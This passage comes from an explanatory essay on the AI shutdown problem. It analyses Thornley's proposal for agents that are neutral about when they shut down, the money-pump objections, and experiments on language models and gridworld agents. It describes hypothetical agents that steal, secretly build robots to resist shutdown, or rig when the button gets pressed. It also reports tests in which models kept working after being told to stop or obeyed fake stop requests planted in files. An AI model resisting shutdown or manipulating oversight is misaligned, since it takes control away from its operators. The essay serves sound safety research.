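But the agent won't adjust these weights when the facts change. Suppose the designers expect few presses and set the weights as if the chance of a press were 0.1. Working normally is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and building the line is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 24 = 22, so the agent will build the line even if the operators announce that they will almost certainly close the factory at noon. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making long-term investments even when they are very likely to shut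 down first. His own agents avoid this only while their weights roughly match the real chances.

### Stealing at the risk of shutdown

A person who was certain that nothing could change their chance of dying might also be reckless. Thornley illustrates this with another agent that wants to raise its user's bank balance. It can work for $1, with a 1 per cent chance of shutting down after the first timestep, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. Either way, it earns another $100 if it is still running at the second timestep.

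| | Total at length 1 | Total at length 2 | Chance of reaching length 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.99 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.01 | $3 |

Stealing pays a dollar more than working at each trajectory length, so a neutral agent always steals, even though working would earn the user far more on average.

Thornley accepts that this is a drawback and gives three replies. Agents will sometimes do things people don't like under any proposal short of training them to do exactly what people want. A neutral agent that steals will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to dislike stealing, for example by lowering the value of the theft from 2 to 0. Working is then better at both lengths, so the agent works.

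He thinks this eases a common worry in AI safety that designers have to get a powerful agent's goals right on the first try because a badly designed agent won't let them try again. Under his proposal, they would only have to get POST right on the first try.

The second reply is the strongest, at least when the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown. The third works only for harm that people notice and can recover from. It also shares a problem that Thornley himself raised, that a trained aversion to manipulating the shutdown button may turn out too narrow. An agent that has learned not to steal might still gamble with the user's savings or sell the user's data.

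The threat of shutdown also gives a neutral agent no reason to behave well. An ordinary maximiser that wanted to keep running would have to avoid whatever led its operators to shut it down. A neutral agent will still respond to other penalties. If it expected a $2 fine for theft at either length, stealing would be worth $0 at length 1 and $100 at length 2, so the agent would work instead. Designers therefore have to build everything they care about into the agent's preferences or into penalties that leave it running.

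Thorstad argues that the loss of performance has no upper limit. In his example, an agent moves around a grid that contains two coins. It has two timesteps to collect them, or five if it first reaches a button that postpones shutdown. Conventionally trained agents often learn to press the button and collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between the shorter and longer runs, and would do so however many coins it could collect in the longer one.

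Neutrality in this example is a training score that is highest when an agent makes every length equally likely. Thornley's condition on lotteries is different but has the same consequence. If the agent in the stealing example could earn $1 million at the second timestep instead of $100, it would still steal for the extra dollar, even though its expected total would be $10,002 from stealing and $990,001 from working.

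Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and thinks developers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting them. The size of the loss depends on the task. When an agent's choices don't affect when it shuts down, as with Exploit and Invest, neutrality need not cause any loss, as long as the weights match the actual probabilities. The loss is greatest when the agent stays running by behaving well.

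### Avoiding accidents

Thornley argues that an agent that doesn't care when it shuts down can still prefer to stay out of traffic. A trajectory's length depends on when the shutdown signal arrives, and a robot crushed by a car may not have received a signal. A trajectory in which the signal never comes also counts as having a length, so the trajectories in which the robot is crushed and stays intact may be equally long. The robot can then prefer the one in which it stays intact.

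In his example, a robot that collects rubbish can cross a busy road at once or wait for a gap in the traffic. The shutdown signal is certain to come at the fifth timestep. If the robot crosses at once, it has a 0.5 chance of getting 1 unit of utility at each of the four timesteps before then, and a 0.5 chance of being hit and getting nothing. If it waits, it gets nothing at the first timestep and 1 unit at each of the next three. The expected utility is 2 for crossing at once and 3 for waiting, so the robot waits.

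This depends on the signal coming at the same time whether or not a car hits the robot. Suppose instead that the operators switch off a damaged robot at once. If the robot crosses, it has a 0.5 chance of a trajectory of length 1 with a utility of 0 and a 0.5 chance of a trajectory of length 4 with a utility of 4. If it waits, it has a small chance of a trajectory of length 1 with a utility of 0, and otherwise gets a trajectory of length 4 with a utility of 3. The two options are equally good at length 1 and crossing is better at length 4, so a neutral robot would cross.

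Designers could prevent this by making the robot dislike damage for its own sake. If being hit by a car had a utility of −10, crossing would total −10 + 4 = −6 and waiting would total 0 + 3 = 3. As with stealing, designers would have to anticipate the problem or correct it after an accident.

The definition of shutdown creates another difficulty. If people tried to stop a neutral agent by cutting off its power without sending a shutdown signal, the agent would treat this as an injury, like being hit by a car, and might resist. Designers could count a loss of power as a shutdown signal, but the agent would then sacrifice nothing to keep its battery charged.

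### Arranging for good news

The 2015 correction gave agents a reason to manage the news by arranging in advance for shutdown to depend on what they later learned. Thornley concedes that neutral agents have a similar incentive. Suppose an agent will see a coin toss at the first timestep and earn $1 at each of the first two timesteps. If the coin lands heads, the agent will earn nothing at the third timestep and then shut down. If it lands tails, the agent has a 0.8 chance of shutting down before the third timestep; otherwise it will earn $3 at that timestep and then shut down.

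Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. The robot lowers the chance of an early shutdown after tails from 0.8 to 0.2. If the agent does nothing, its average total at length 3 is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50. If it builds the robot, the average is (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ $3.33, because tails makes up a larger share of the length-3 trajectories. Its total at length 2 is $2 either way, so by Neutrality it builds the robot.

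The table compares these options with two others. The last row is not in Thornley's paper.

| Option | Average at length 2 | Average at length 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Build the robot for free | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Build the robot for $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |
| Arrange an early shutdown if the coin lands heads | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |

Thornley doesn't expect such cases to cause much trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the toss, because once the coin has landed tails, it won't resist shutdown if resisting would lower its earnings at both remaining possible lengths, as it would here. Commitments also use up resources. If building the robot costs $1, the agent does better at both lengths by doing nothing.

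The second of these replies depends on how much is at stake. When a dollar counts equally at both lengths, a neutral+ agent will build the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. If the agent could earn $3,000 after tails instead of $3, it would pay up to about $417. To deter such commitments, people would have to make them more expensive as agents had more to gain.

As with newly built agents, Thornley argues that a neutral agent would give up nothing to hide the robot, so people would probably notice it and could shut the agent down. This assumes that they would do so. Suppose that building the robot costs 10 cents openly and 20 cents secretly. If people respond to an open attempt by shutting the agent down at once, the open plan has a total of about $5.13 and the secret plan about $4.93, so the agent builds the robot openly. If they instead dismantle the robot and leave the agent running,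 the open plan's total is only $4.30, so the agent builds the robot secretly. Operators who want a neutral agent to be open about its plans should therefore respond to bad behaviour by shutting it down.

Thornley suggests that an agent that could easily bind itself to future actions would probably commit to shutting down at once unless it got the very best news. The last row of the table supports this. The agent raises its average at length 3 to $5 by arranging to shut down early if the coin lands heads, and building the robot as well would not raise it further.

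He describes this kind of commitment as fairly benign. It is safer than resisting shutdown, but it could make the agent much less useful. Suppose an agent will earn $50 if a coin lands heads and $60 if it lands tails, apart from a tiny chance that the agent shuts down first and earns nothing. If the agent arranges to shut down before earning anything when the coin lands heads, its average earnings at the longer length rise from $55 to $60, and its earnings at the shorter length stay at zero. A neutral agent would do this if the arrangement were free, although it would cut the user's expected earnings from about $55 to about $30.

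All of these cases relate to how neutral agents violate Independence. In the earlier example, Y produces slightly less than X in a long trajectory but makes a long trajectory much more likely, so choosing Y is like giving something up to resist shutdown. A neutral agent prefers X to Y, but mixing each equally with Z, a long trajectory with a poor result, reverses its preference.

Suppose that a coin toss gives the agent Z if it lands heads and a choice between X and Y if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent would like to commit to Y, because Y makes the long trajectories after tails more likely, so the poor result after heads has less effect on its average at length 2. Once the coin has landed tails, Z is no longer possible, and the agent chooses X.

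An agent that foresaw this might rewrite its own preferences so that it would choose Y after tails, and it would then resist shutdown. Thornley takes this possibility seriously but replies much as he does about the robot, and adds that an agent would probably find it difficult to rewrite its preferences.

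## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited or will be completed

A neutral agent might rewrite its own preferences because they violate Independence. An older worry concerns Completeness, the axiom that Thornley's proposal deliberately gives up. An agent with preferential gaps may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A capable agent that noticed this might fill in the missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley's Second Theorem would then apply, and the agent would often prefer one shutdown time to another.

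### The money pump, trade by trade

A "money pump" is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have had for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes one for a person who has no preference between an apple and an orange. The person also has no preference between a slightly bruised apple and the orange, but would rather have a fresh apple than a bruised one.

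1. The person has the fresh apple, and a trader offers the orange in exchange. The person has no preference between them, so may accept.
2. The trader then offers the bruised apple for the orange. The person has no preference here either, so may accept again.

The person now has a bruised apple and could have kept the fresh one. Someone indifferent between the fresh apple and the orange would avoid this loss, because they would prefer the orange to the bruised apple and refuse the second trade.

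The same trades work on an agent that satisfies POST, if it is certain how long each trajectory will be. Suppose the parcel sorter is going to shut down at noon after sorting 3 batches. It can switch to running all day and sorting 10, and then switch back to shutting down at noon, but with only 2 batches sorted. It has no preference in either choice. If it decides each time by tossing a fair coin, it will end up with only 2 batches a quarter of the time.

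Gustafsson calls this pump "non-forcing", because nothing in the person's preferences requires them to accept either trade. The trader can't rely on it to make money, because the person may keep the orange, in which case the trader has merely swapped an orange for an apple. Gustafsson still thinks the pump reveals something irrational. He argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, then either one of the choices was irrational or the person's beliefs or preferences were. A rule that prohibited only the sequence could never guide anyone, since people make their choices one at a time. Neither trade looks irrational by itself, so the irrationality may lie in the gap in the person's preferences.

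### Making a plan and sticking to it

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley notes that philosophers usually conclude from money pumps that rational agents must satisfy an axiom, while writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. He objects that neither conclusion is a theorem, because a money-pump argument makes substantive assumptions that may be false. The pump for Completeness assumes that the agent ignores what it has already turned down. An agent could instead have a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. A person with this policy could swap the fresh apple for the orange but would then refuse the bruised apple.

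This is a form of "resolute choice", which means making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson and some other philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, because they think a person's preference between two options shouldn't depend on past events. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent. Resolute choice is clearly possible, and if developers can train agents to do it, money pumps give those agents no reason to complete their preferences.

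The reply shows that an agent can keep its preferential gaps and avoid this money pump. It doesn't show that the same policy works in longer and less predictable series of choices, or that the gaps will still affect what the agent does.

### Petersen's choice rule

Sami Petersen takes up both questions in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent "unexploitable" if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The person with the apple is unexploitable but may not be opportunistic.

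Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), tells the agent which plans it may follow at each point:

- **The plan must be acceptable now.** The agent rejects any plan if it prefers another available one. It also rejects any plan that it ranks exactly level with a rejected one.
- **The plan must not have been worse earlier.** If several plans are acceptable now, the agent rejects any that it previously liked less than another of them.

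The rule works in the money pump only if the agent remembers which outcomes were possible at the start: the fresh apple, the orange and the bruised apple. The rule excludes plans that end with the bruised apple because the fresh one is better, but it allows the agent to keep the fresh apple or to stop at the orange. After the first trade, the agent has no preference between the orange and the bruised apple, so it follows its earlier ranking of the plans and keeps the orange. The rule never requires the agent to choose something it currently likes less.

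Petersen proves several results about agents whose preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, a condition weaker than Transitivity. Even if such an agent looks only one step ahead, no series of trades with known outcomes can force it into a loss. If it plans ahead and replans at every step, DSM also makes it opportunistic, since it can reach only outcomes that were acceptable at the start.

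Agents can also plan by backward induction, working out their last choice first. Thornley noted in a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* that agents with gaps who plan this way do well in the apple pump but badly in some other pumps, and concluded that they would have to be resolute. Petersen confirms that ordinary backward induction can fail, but proves that it succeeds if the agent uses DSM.

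The proofs need more assumptions under uncertainty. For an agent that plans afresh at each step, Petersen's result holds if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition would fail if, for example, someone predicted the agent's plans and acted on the prediction. The result for agents that use backward induction doesn't need this condition. Both proofs assume that the agent values an uncertain plan by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and that it has a preference only when all the value functions in a set agree. A neutral agent doesn't value plans this way, so neither result covers it.

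### Whether repeated choice fills the gaps

An agent might avoid every money pump and still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling", where the agent's past choices leave it fewer and fewer permissible options, until the gaps in its preferences no longer affect what it does.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling takes place if the agent knows what choices it may face, or at least how likely they are. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, it will predictably reach the hay, but it could equally have started toward the water. Similarly, an agent that picks one of several acceptable plans will predictably follow it, but the other plans were just as acceptable at the outset. Petersen acknowledges that this part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a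 proof.

The agent may also face choices that it had never thought of. Petersen proves that its gaps are unaffected if these choices only offer new routes to outcomes it already knew about. If they offer new outcomes, some trammelling can occur. Suppose the person swaps the fresh apple for the orange without imagining that anyone will offer a bruised apple. When the offer comes, the only way to avoid a loss is to keep the orange. The person will then reliably keep it, as if they preferred the orange to the bruised apple.

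Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the agent's options fall into classes, so that it can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. However many new choices it meets, its choice will stay open between the best options from each class, and there are at least as many of these as there are classes.

Trajectories under POST fit this description if the agent has no gaps between trajectories of the same length. Each length is then a class, so with 50 possible lengths, the agent's choice stays open among at least 50 trajectories, the best of each length. Trammelling may still lead it to choose the best short trajectory over a mediocre long one. The proof also leaves out chance events, and Petersen only suspects that including them would make little difference. This omission is serious for Thornley's purposes, because he argues that competent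 agents are always choosing between lotteries.

### Wentworth's objection about timing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Petersen's post that the argument only moves the problem to when the agent starts up. On his reading, the agent picks a plan then and afterward behaves like an agent with complete preferences. In his view, whether another plan was also permissible doesn't matter for the shutdown problem, because an agent that happens to pick a plan that keeps the button from being pressed will actively prevent its operators from pressing it.

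Petersen agreed that DSM alone doesn't make an agent shutdownable. He needs the other plans to be permissible because an agent with no preference between several trajectories has no reason to shift probability from one to another. Thornley's other conditions then have to stop the agent from interfering with the button.

He also denied that a single choice shows that the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent has options A and B and an improved version of each, A+ and B+, and has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. Offered A, A+ or B, it will choose A+ or B. That choice would also fit an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between A+ and B and prefers both to A. But an agent with those preferences would always choose B+ when offered A+, B or B+, whereas this agent might choose A+.

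That is a good answer to the claim that the agent has secretly completed its preferences. It is less helpful to operators, who want to know what the agent will do with its shutdown button on a particular occasion. That depends on Thornley's other conditions.

### Trading pressed for unpressed outcomes

Wentworth makes a more specific objection in *What's hard about the shutdown problem*. He uses "no preference" differently from Thornley. In his sense, an agent has no preference between two outcomes if it won't give up either to get the other. He and David Lorell had earlier modelled such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences, that accepts a trade only if no subagent objects.

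In the simplest version for shutdown, one subagent always prefers the button to be unpressed and the other always prefers it to be pressed. Each cares about results only in the case it prefers. The committee turns down any trade that makes a press more or less likely, because one of the subagents objects. Operators want this behaviour, but the subagents can undermine it by making a deal.

Suppose that quiet days and busy days are equally common at the parcel depot. The operators press the button at noon on busy days, perhaps because they need the floor for something else, and leave it alone on quiet days. The agent can arrange in advance to have this the other way round:

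| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Runs all day, sorts 8 batches | Shuts down at noon, sorts 2 batches |
| Swap the days | Shuts down at noon, sorts 2 batches | Runs all day, sorts 10 batches |

The agent still shuts down on half of all days and sorts 2 batches when it does. On the other days it sorts 10 batches instead of 8. The first subagent gains and the second loses nothing, so the committee agrees to the swap. The operators lose control of the button, because it now gets pressed when they want the agent running and not when they want it off.

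Petersen replied that his results don't depend on subagents, and that a single agent with gaps is different from a group of bargaining agents. He accepted that collusion would be a major obstacle to building an agent out of subagents. He also argued that an agent following DSM could not predictably do better by its own standards, so it would have no reason to commit to anything else.

This last point doesn't remove the problem. An agent following DSM can't do better because it already takes every gain it can foresee, and the swap is a gain. It prefers an even chance of 2 or 10 batches, at the matching lengths, to an even chance of 2 or 8. If the swap is free, DSM therefore rules out leaving the button alone on both kinds of day, even if there are no subagents and no gap closes.

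Thornley argues instead that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. In his paperclip example, resisting shutdown yields one fewer paperclip whether the trajectory turns out to be short or long, so the agent already prefers to allow shutdown. For trammelling to interfere, the agent would first have to choose between one short trajectory and one long one, and only later between the two lotteries that contain them. This would require giving some trajectories zero probability in the first choice and a positive probability in the second, which an agent that updates its beliefs by conditionalization never does.

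His answer works when resisting is worse at every trajectory-length, but the swap at the depot is better for the agent on full days and no worse on short ones, so Neutrality favours it. If the swap took the time needed to sort half a batch every day, the totals under Neutrality+ would be 1.5 + 9.5 = 11 for swapping and 2 + 8 = 10 for leaving the button alone, and the agent would still swap. It would stop gaining only if the swap took a full batch's sorting time each day. Thornley later conceded this incentive in his case of the coin toss and the robot, where the agent also arranges for shutdown to depend on what it learns. Wentworth's objection is therefore sound, although "completing" is a misleading name for it.

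### Lederman's theorem

Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with a rich enough set of preferential gaps must give up something besides completeness. The proof depends on Negative Dominance, Thornley's premise that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some result of the first to some result of the second.

Lederman's example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer prefers any change that brings more of one fruit and no less of the other, but has no preference between (0, 0), which is no change, and either (4, −2) or (−2, 4). Lederman also assumes that when only one kind of fruit is at stake, the consumer values a lottery at its average. The conflict then follows in four steps:

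1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges. By Independence, so is a lottery with an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. Improve two of these results by adding four oranges to (−4, 0) and four apples to (0, −4). They become (−4, 4) and (4, −4). By Independence, the consumer prefers the improved lottery to no change.
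3. Two of the four results now have four oranges, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), and their average is (−2, 4). The other two have four apples, (4, 0) and (4, −4), and their average is (4, −2). By Independence, the lottery is exactly as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2).
4. The consumer therefore prefers this even chance to no change. But they don't prefer either of its results to no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

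The gaps don't have to be wide for this to work. Lederman shows that the consumer can accept many trades between apples and oranges, as long as there are gaps in both directions, and can be averse to risk. He keeps Negative Dominance and proves it consistent with a fairly strong theory that has only a restricted form of Independence. The more common approach in economics represents an agent by a set of utility functions and gives the agent a preference only when all the functions agree. That approach keeps Independence, so it has to give up Negative Dominance in cases like this one. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue against gaps in rankings of lives and outcomes, and suggests that people who want to keep such gaps would most naturally reject the principle.

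A neutral agent satisfies Negative Dominance and violates Independence, so it is on Lederman's side of this divide. But his theorem isn't what forces it to choose between the two conditions, because the proof needs options that are better in one respect and worse in another, with preferences along each dimension. Under POST, no amount of improvement creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

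An agent can satisfy POST, Independence and Negative Dominance together. Suppose it prefers one lottery to another only if both give every trajectory-length the same probability, and the first has higher expected utility at some length and no lower at any other. Mixing both lotteries with a third keeps the probabilities equal and never changes which is better, so Independence holds. Negative Dominance holds because higher expected utility at some length requires at least one better result at that length.

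This agent would be no use for the shutdown problem, because allowing shutdown and resisting it give the trajectory-lengths different probabilities. It would therefore have no preference between allowing and resisting, and would sometimes resist even when resisting had drawbacks. To rule that out, Neutrality has to cover comparisons between lotteries whose probabilities differ, and those comparisons violate Independence. Lederman's theorem would apply directly to a POST-agent that also had preferential gaps between trajectories of the same length, for example if it had no fixed rate of exchange between saving its user money and saving them time.

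### A pump for neutral agents

The fruit trades may never work against a neutral+ agent, because it has no gaps between same-length lotteries. But its violation of Independence exposes it to a different money pump. In the earlier paperclip example, X produces 1 paperclip in a short trajectory or 6 in a long one, Y produces 1 or 5 respectively, and the agent gets to choose between them only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, it would rather be committed to Y, but after tails it prefers X.

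A trader could exploit this by charging a tenth of a paperclip to bind the agent to Y before the toss. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, the agent's total is about 3.6 if it pays and 2.8 if it doesn't, so it pays. If the coin lands heads, it has paid for nothing. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to release it for another tenth. X totals 6.6 after both fees and Y totals 5.8 after one, so the agent pays again, and has then paid twice for a choice it could have made for free.

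An agent that foresaw the second offer would refuse the first. A resolute agent would also escape, by planning to choose Y and then sticking to the plan without being forced to. But choosing Y after tails means giving up a paperclip in the long trajectory to make that trajectory more likely, which Neutrality is supposed to prevent. Thornley's reassurance about such cases was that the agent would have to commit itself in advance, which uses up resources, but a fully resolute agent can commit itself without using any.

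Petersen's rule is safer here because it uses past rankings only to break ties. After tails the agent prefers X, so Y is no longer acceptable and the agent allows shutdown. It thereby carries out a plan that it ranked below another before the toss, so it isn't opportunistic in Petersen's sense. Designers who want a neutral agent to stay shutdownable would have to train it to stick to its plans when it has no preference and to abandon them when it does. The agent would still have a reason to give something up to bind itself.

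## What training produces in simple agents and language models

Because designers can't write an agent's preferences directly, they train the agent and then find out how it chooses. The theorems about neutral agents are therefore useful only if training can produce such agents. Researchers have tested how often current AI models resist shutdown, and whether a specially designed reward makes simple agents and small language models neutral about being shut down.

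### How often current models keep working

Thorstad describes an experiment from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

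These models had a task to finish and no instruction to allow the shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow it lowered the resistance rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that they should do so even if it interrupted their work lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2 per cent.

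Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested when they told the models that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after reading that, so unclear instructions are probably the better explanation for the resistance in this task. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, and that continuing it did no harm.

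Biyani and colleagues tested seven newer models on more varied work. They took records of AI agents doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop at one of ten points, and recorded how each model responded. They used six kinds of request and ran 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4 per cent on recorded conversations with real developers.

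The table gives each model's Terminal-Bench results with and without the signature check. The last column is from a separate test without the check, in which the researchers planted a fake request in a file or other data that the model read while working. In that test, the model was supposed to carry on with its task.

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
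|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't tell who sent a request risks either ignoring its operator or obeying an impostor. Gemini obeyed most of the fake requests, while Qwen obeyed none but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. A signature check helps a model identify the sender, but in the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. A milder failure, in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, made up 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant replies in these conversations.

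These tests mainly check whether the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, which is the first clause of the shutdown problem. The theorems concern attempts to influence whether anyone presses it. A model that carries on fixing a bug is disobeying, but it isn't necessarily attempting that.

### Goals that fit the same training

A model's good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) prove a theorem about this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and that the agent maximises its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reward function must produce the right behaviour in the states the agent met during training, but many functions do this and differ only in the rewards they give to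 other states.

Now suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, it collects the reward for the shutdown state once. If it stays on, it can reach another state and keep returning to it. Neither state appeared in training.

Suppose the reward is 10 for shutdown and 1 for each visit to the other state, and that repeated visits are worth five visits after discounting. Shutting down is then worth 10 and staying on is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and staying on is worth 50, so the agent stays on. The agent behaves the same way in training in both cases.

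If rewards are positive, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the other state always turns a function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. A function that favours shutdown must give it the larger reward, because the agent receives that reward only once and can collect the other repeatedly. The swap moves the larger reward to the state the agent can revisit, where it is worth even more. But a swap doesn't always turn a function that favours staying on into one that favours shutdown. If the rewards are 3 for shutdown and 2 for the other state, staying on is worth 10 and shutdown 3. After a swap, staying on is worth 15 and shutdown 2.

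If all the reward functions that fit the training are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one half. Shutdown becomes less likely as the number of states the agent can revisit grows. With nine such states, the agent shuts down only if shutdown has a higher reward than all nine, and the chance of that is at most one in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that the functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. This person will almost certainly leave it alone. On Krakovna and Kramár's assumption, an artificial agent would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. But current AI models learn to recognise features that situations share, such as theft, and usually respond to them sensibly in new cases. An agent could likewise learn that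 it should honour shutdown requests.

This is a strong objection to the probabilities. Biyani and colleagues also found failure rates far below one half when models could check a request's signature, even though the models are unlikely to have met those exact situations in training. The swap is still valid, and it shows that an agent can behave well in training and still resist shutdown later. How often that happens depends on how training generalises, which the theorem doesn't model. The theorem also assumes that the agent never reached the shutdown state in training, but developers can make sure it does by including shutdowns.

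### A reward for varying the trajectory-length

Thornley's proposal requires agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Thornley and colleagues designed a reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), to train agents to satisfy POST.

They tested it on agents that move around a small grid and collect coins of different values. An agent shuts down after a fixed number of timesteps unless it steps on a button that delays shutdown, so it chooses its own trajectory-length. It plays the same grid many times. Each run is a "mini-episode", and a series of runs is a "meta-episode". In mini-episode number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

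λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1,
- a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same trajectory-length as now,
- k is the number of lengths available, and
- m is the greatest total value the agent could collect at that length.

The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen this length by now if it had divided its runs equally. If the agent has chosen the length more often than that, the exponent is positive and the reward shrinks. If it has chosen the length less often, the reward grows.

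Suppose λ is 0.9, a run can have one of two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can. The agent earns 1 on the first run. On the second, it earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if the run is the same length as the first, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, if it is the other length.

An agent that remembered its earlier runs could alternate between shorter and longer ones. To prevent this, the designers make every mini-episode look the same and give the agent no memory of the others, so it can only choose the longer run with some fixed probability p each time. The chance that two runs have different lengths is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The advantage of randomizing evenly grows over a longer series. In 64 mini-episodes, an agent that always chose the same length would earn a total reward of about 19, and one that chose each length with probability one half would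 earn about 67 on average.

The reward also encourages the agent to collect as many coins as it can at whichever length it chooses, because the discount factor is always positive and more coins therefore always earn more. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, the best policy chooses every length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each. To prove that equal probabilities are best, they start with a policy that favours one length, equalise the two probabilities in one mini-episode at a time, and show that the expected reward rises at each step.

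### The Neutrality and Usefulness scores

Two scores measure how closely an agent follows this policy. In both, P(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l.

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

The Neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. In the second formula, C is the total value of the coins the agent collects, with later coins counting for slightly less. The Usefulness score is therefore the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available at its chosen length.

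For example, suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a delay button and reach a coin worth 4 in a long run. An agent that always presses the button and takes the 4 has a Usefulness of 1 and a Neutrality of 0. An agent that presses it half the time and takes the most valuable coin it can reach in each run scores 1 on both. If that agent took only the coin worth 2 in its long runs, its Usefulness would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

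A high Neutrality score doesn't guarantee that an agent satisfies the Neutrality condition, because the score covers only choices in which the agent knows what it will get.

### First results in small grids

In their first experiments, Thornley and colleagues used a simple learning algorithm that stores a separate set of probabilities for each state. Their main grid had three coins and a button that extended the run from four timesteps to eight. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward was just the value of each coin.

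The default agents nearly always pressed the button. By the end of training, they had an average Neutrality of 0.20 and Usefulness of 0.94. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and had a Neutrality of 0.99 and Usefulness of 0.90. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, because each run trained them for Neutrality and Usefulness at once.

Eight other grids gave similar results. In one, the most valuable coin was available only in the shorter run. The default agents always chose that run, while the DReST agents still chose at random. In another, the most valuable coin was far from the start, and neither kind of agent learned to find it.

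The formula requires m, the most an agent could collect at each length, and designers may not know m for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving it out. They used a grid with one coin at each length, and kept one coin's value at 1 while varying the other's. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose their less common length at least 11 per cent of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be good enough. Lowering λ would allow a rougher estimate, but in other tests a low λ combined with a long meta-episode made training unstable.

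These agents were trained and tested in the same grid, so the results show that DReST can produce the intended behaviour, but not that the behaviour generalizes to new environments.

### New grids and language models

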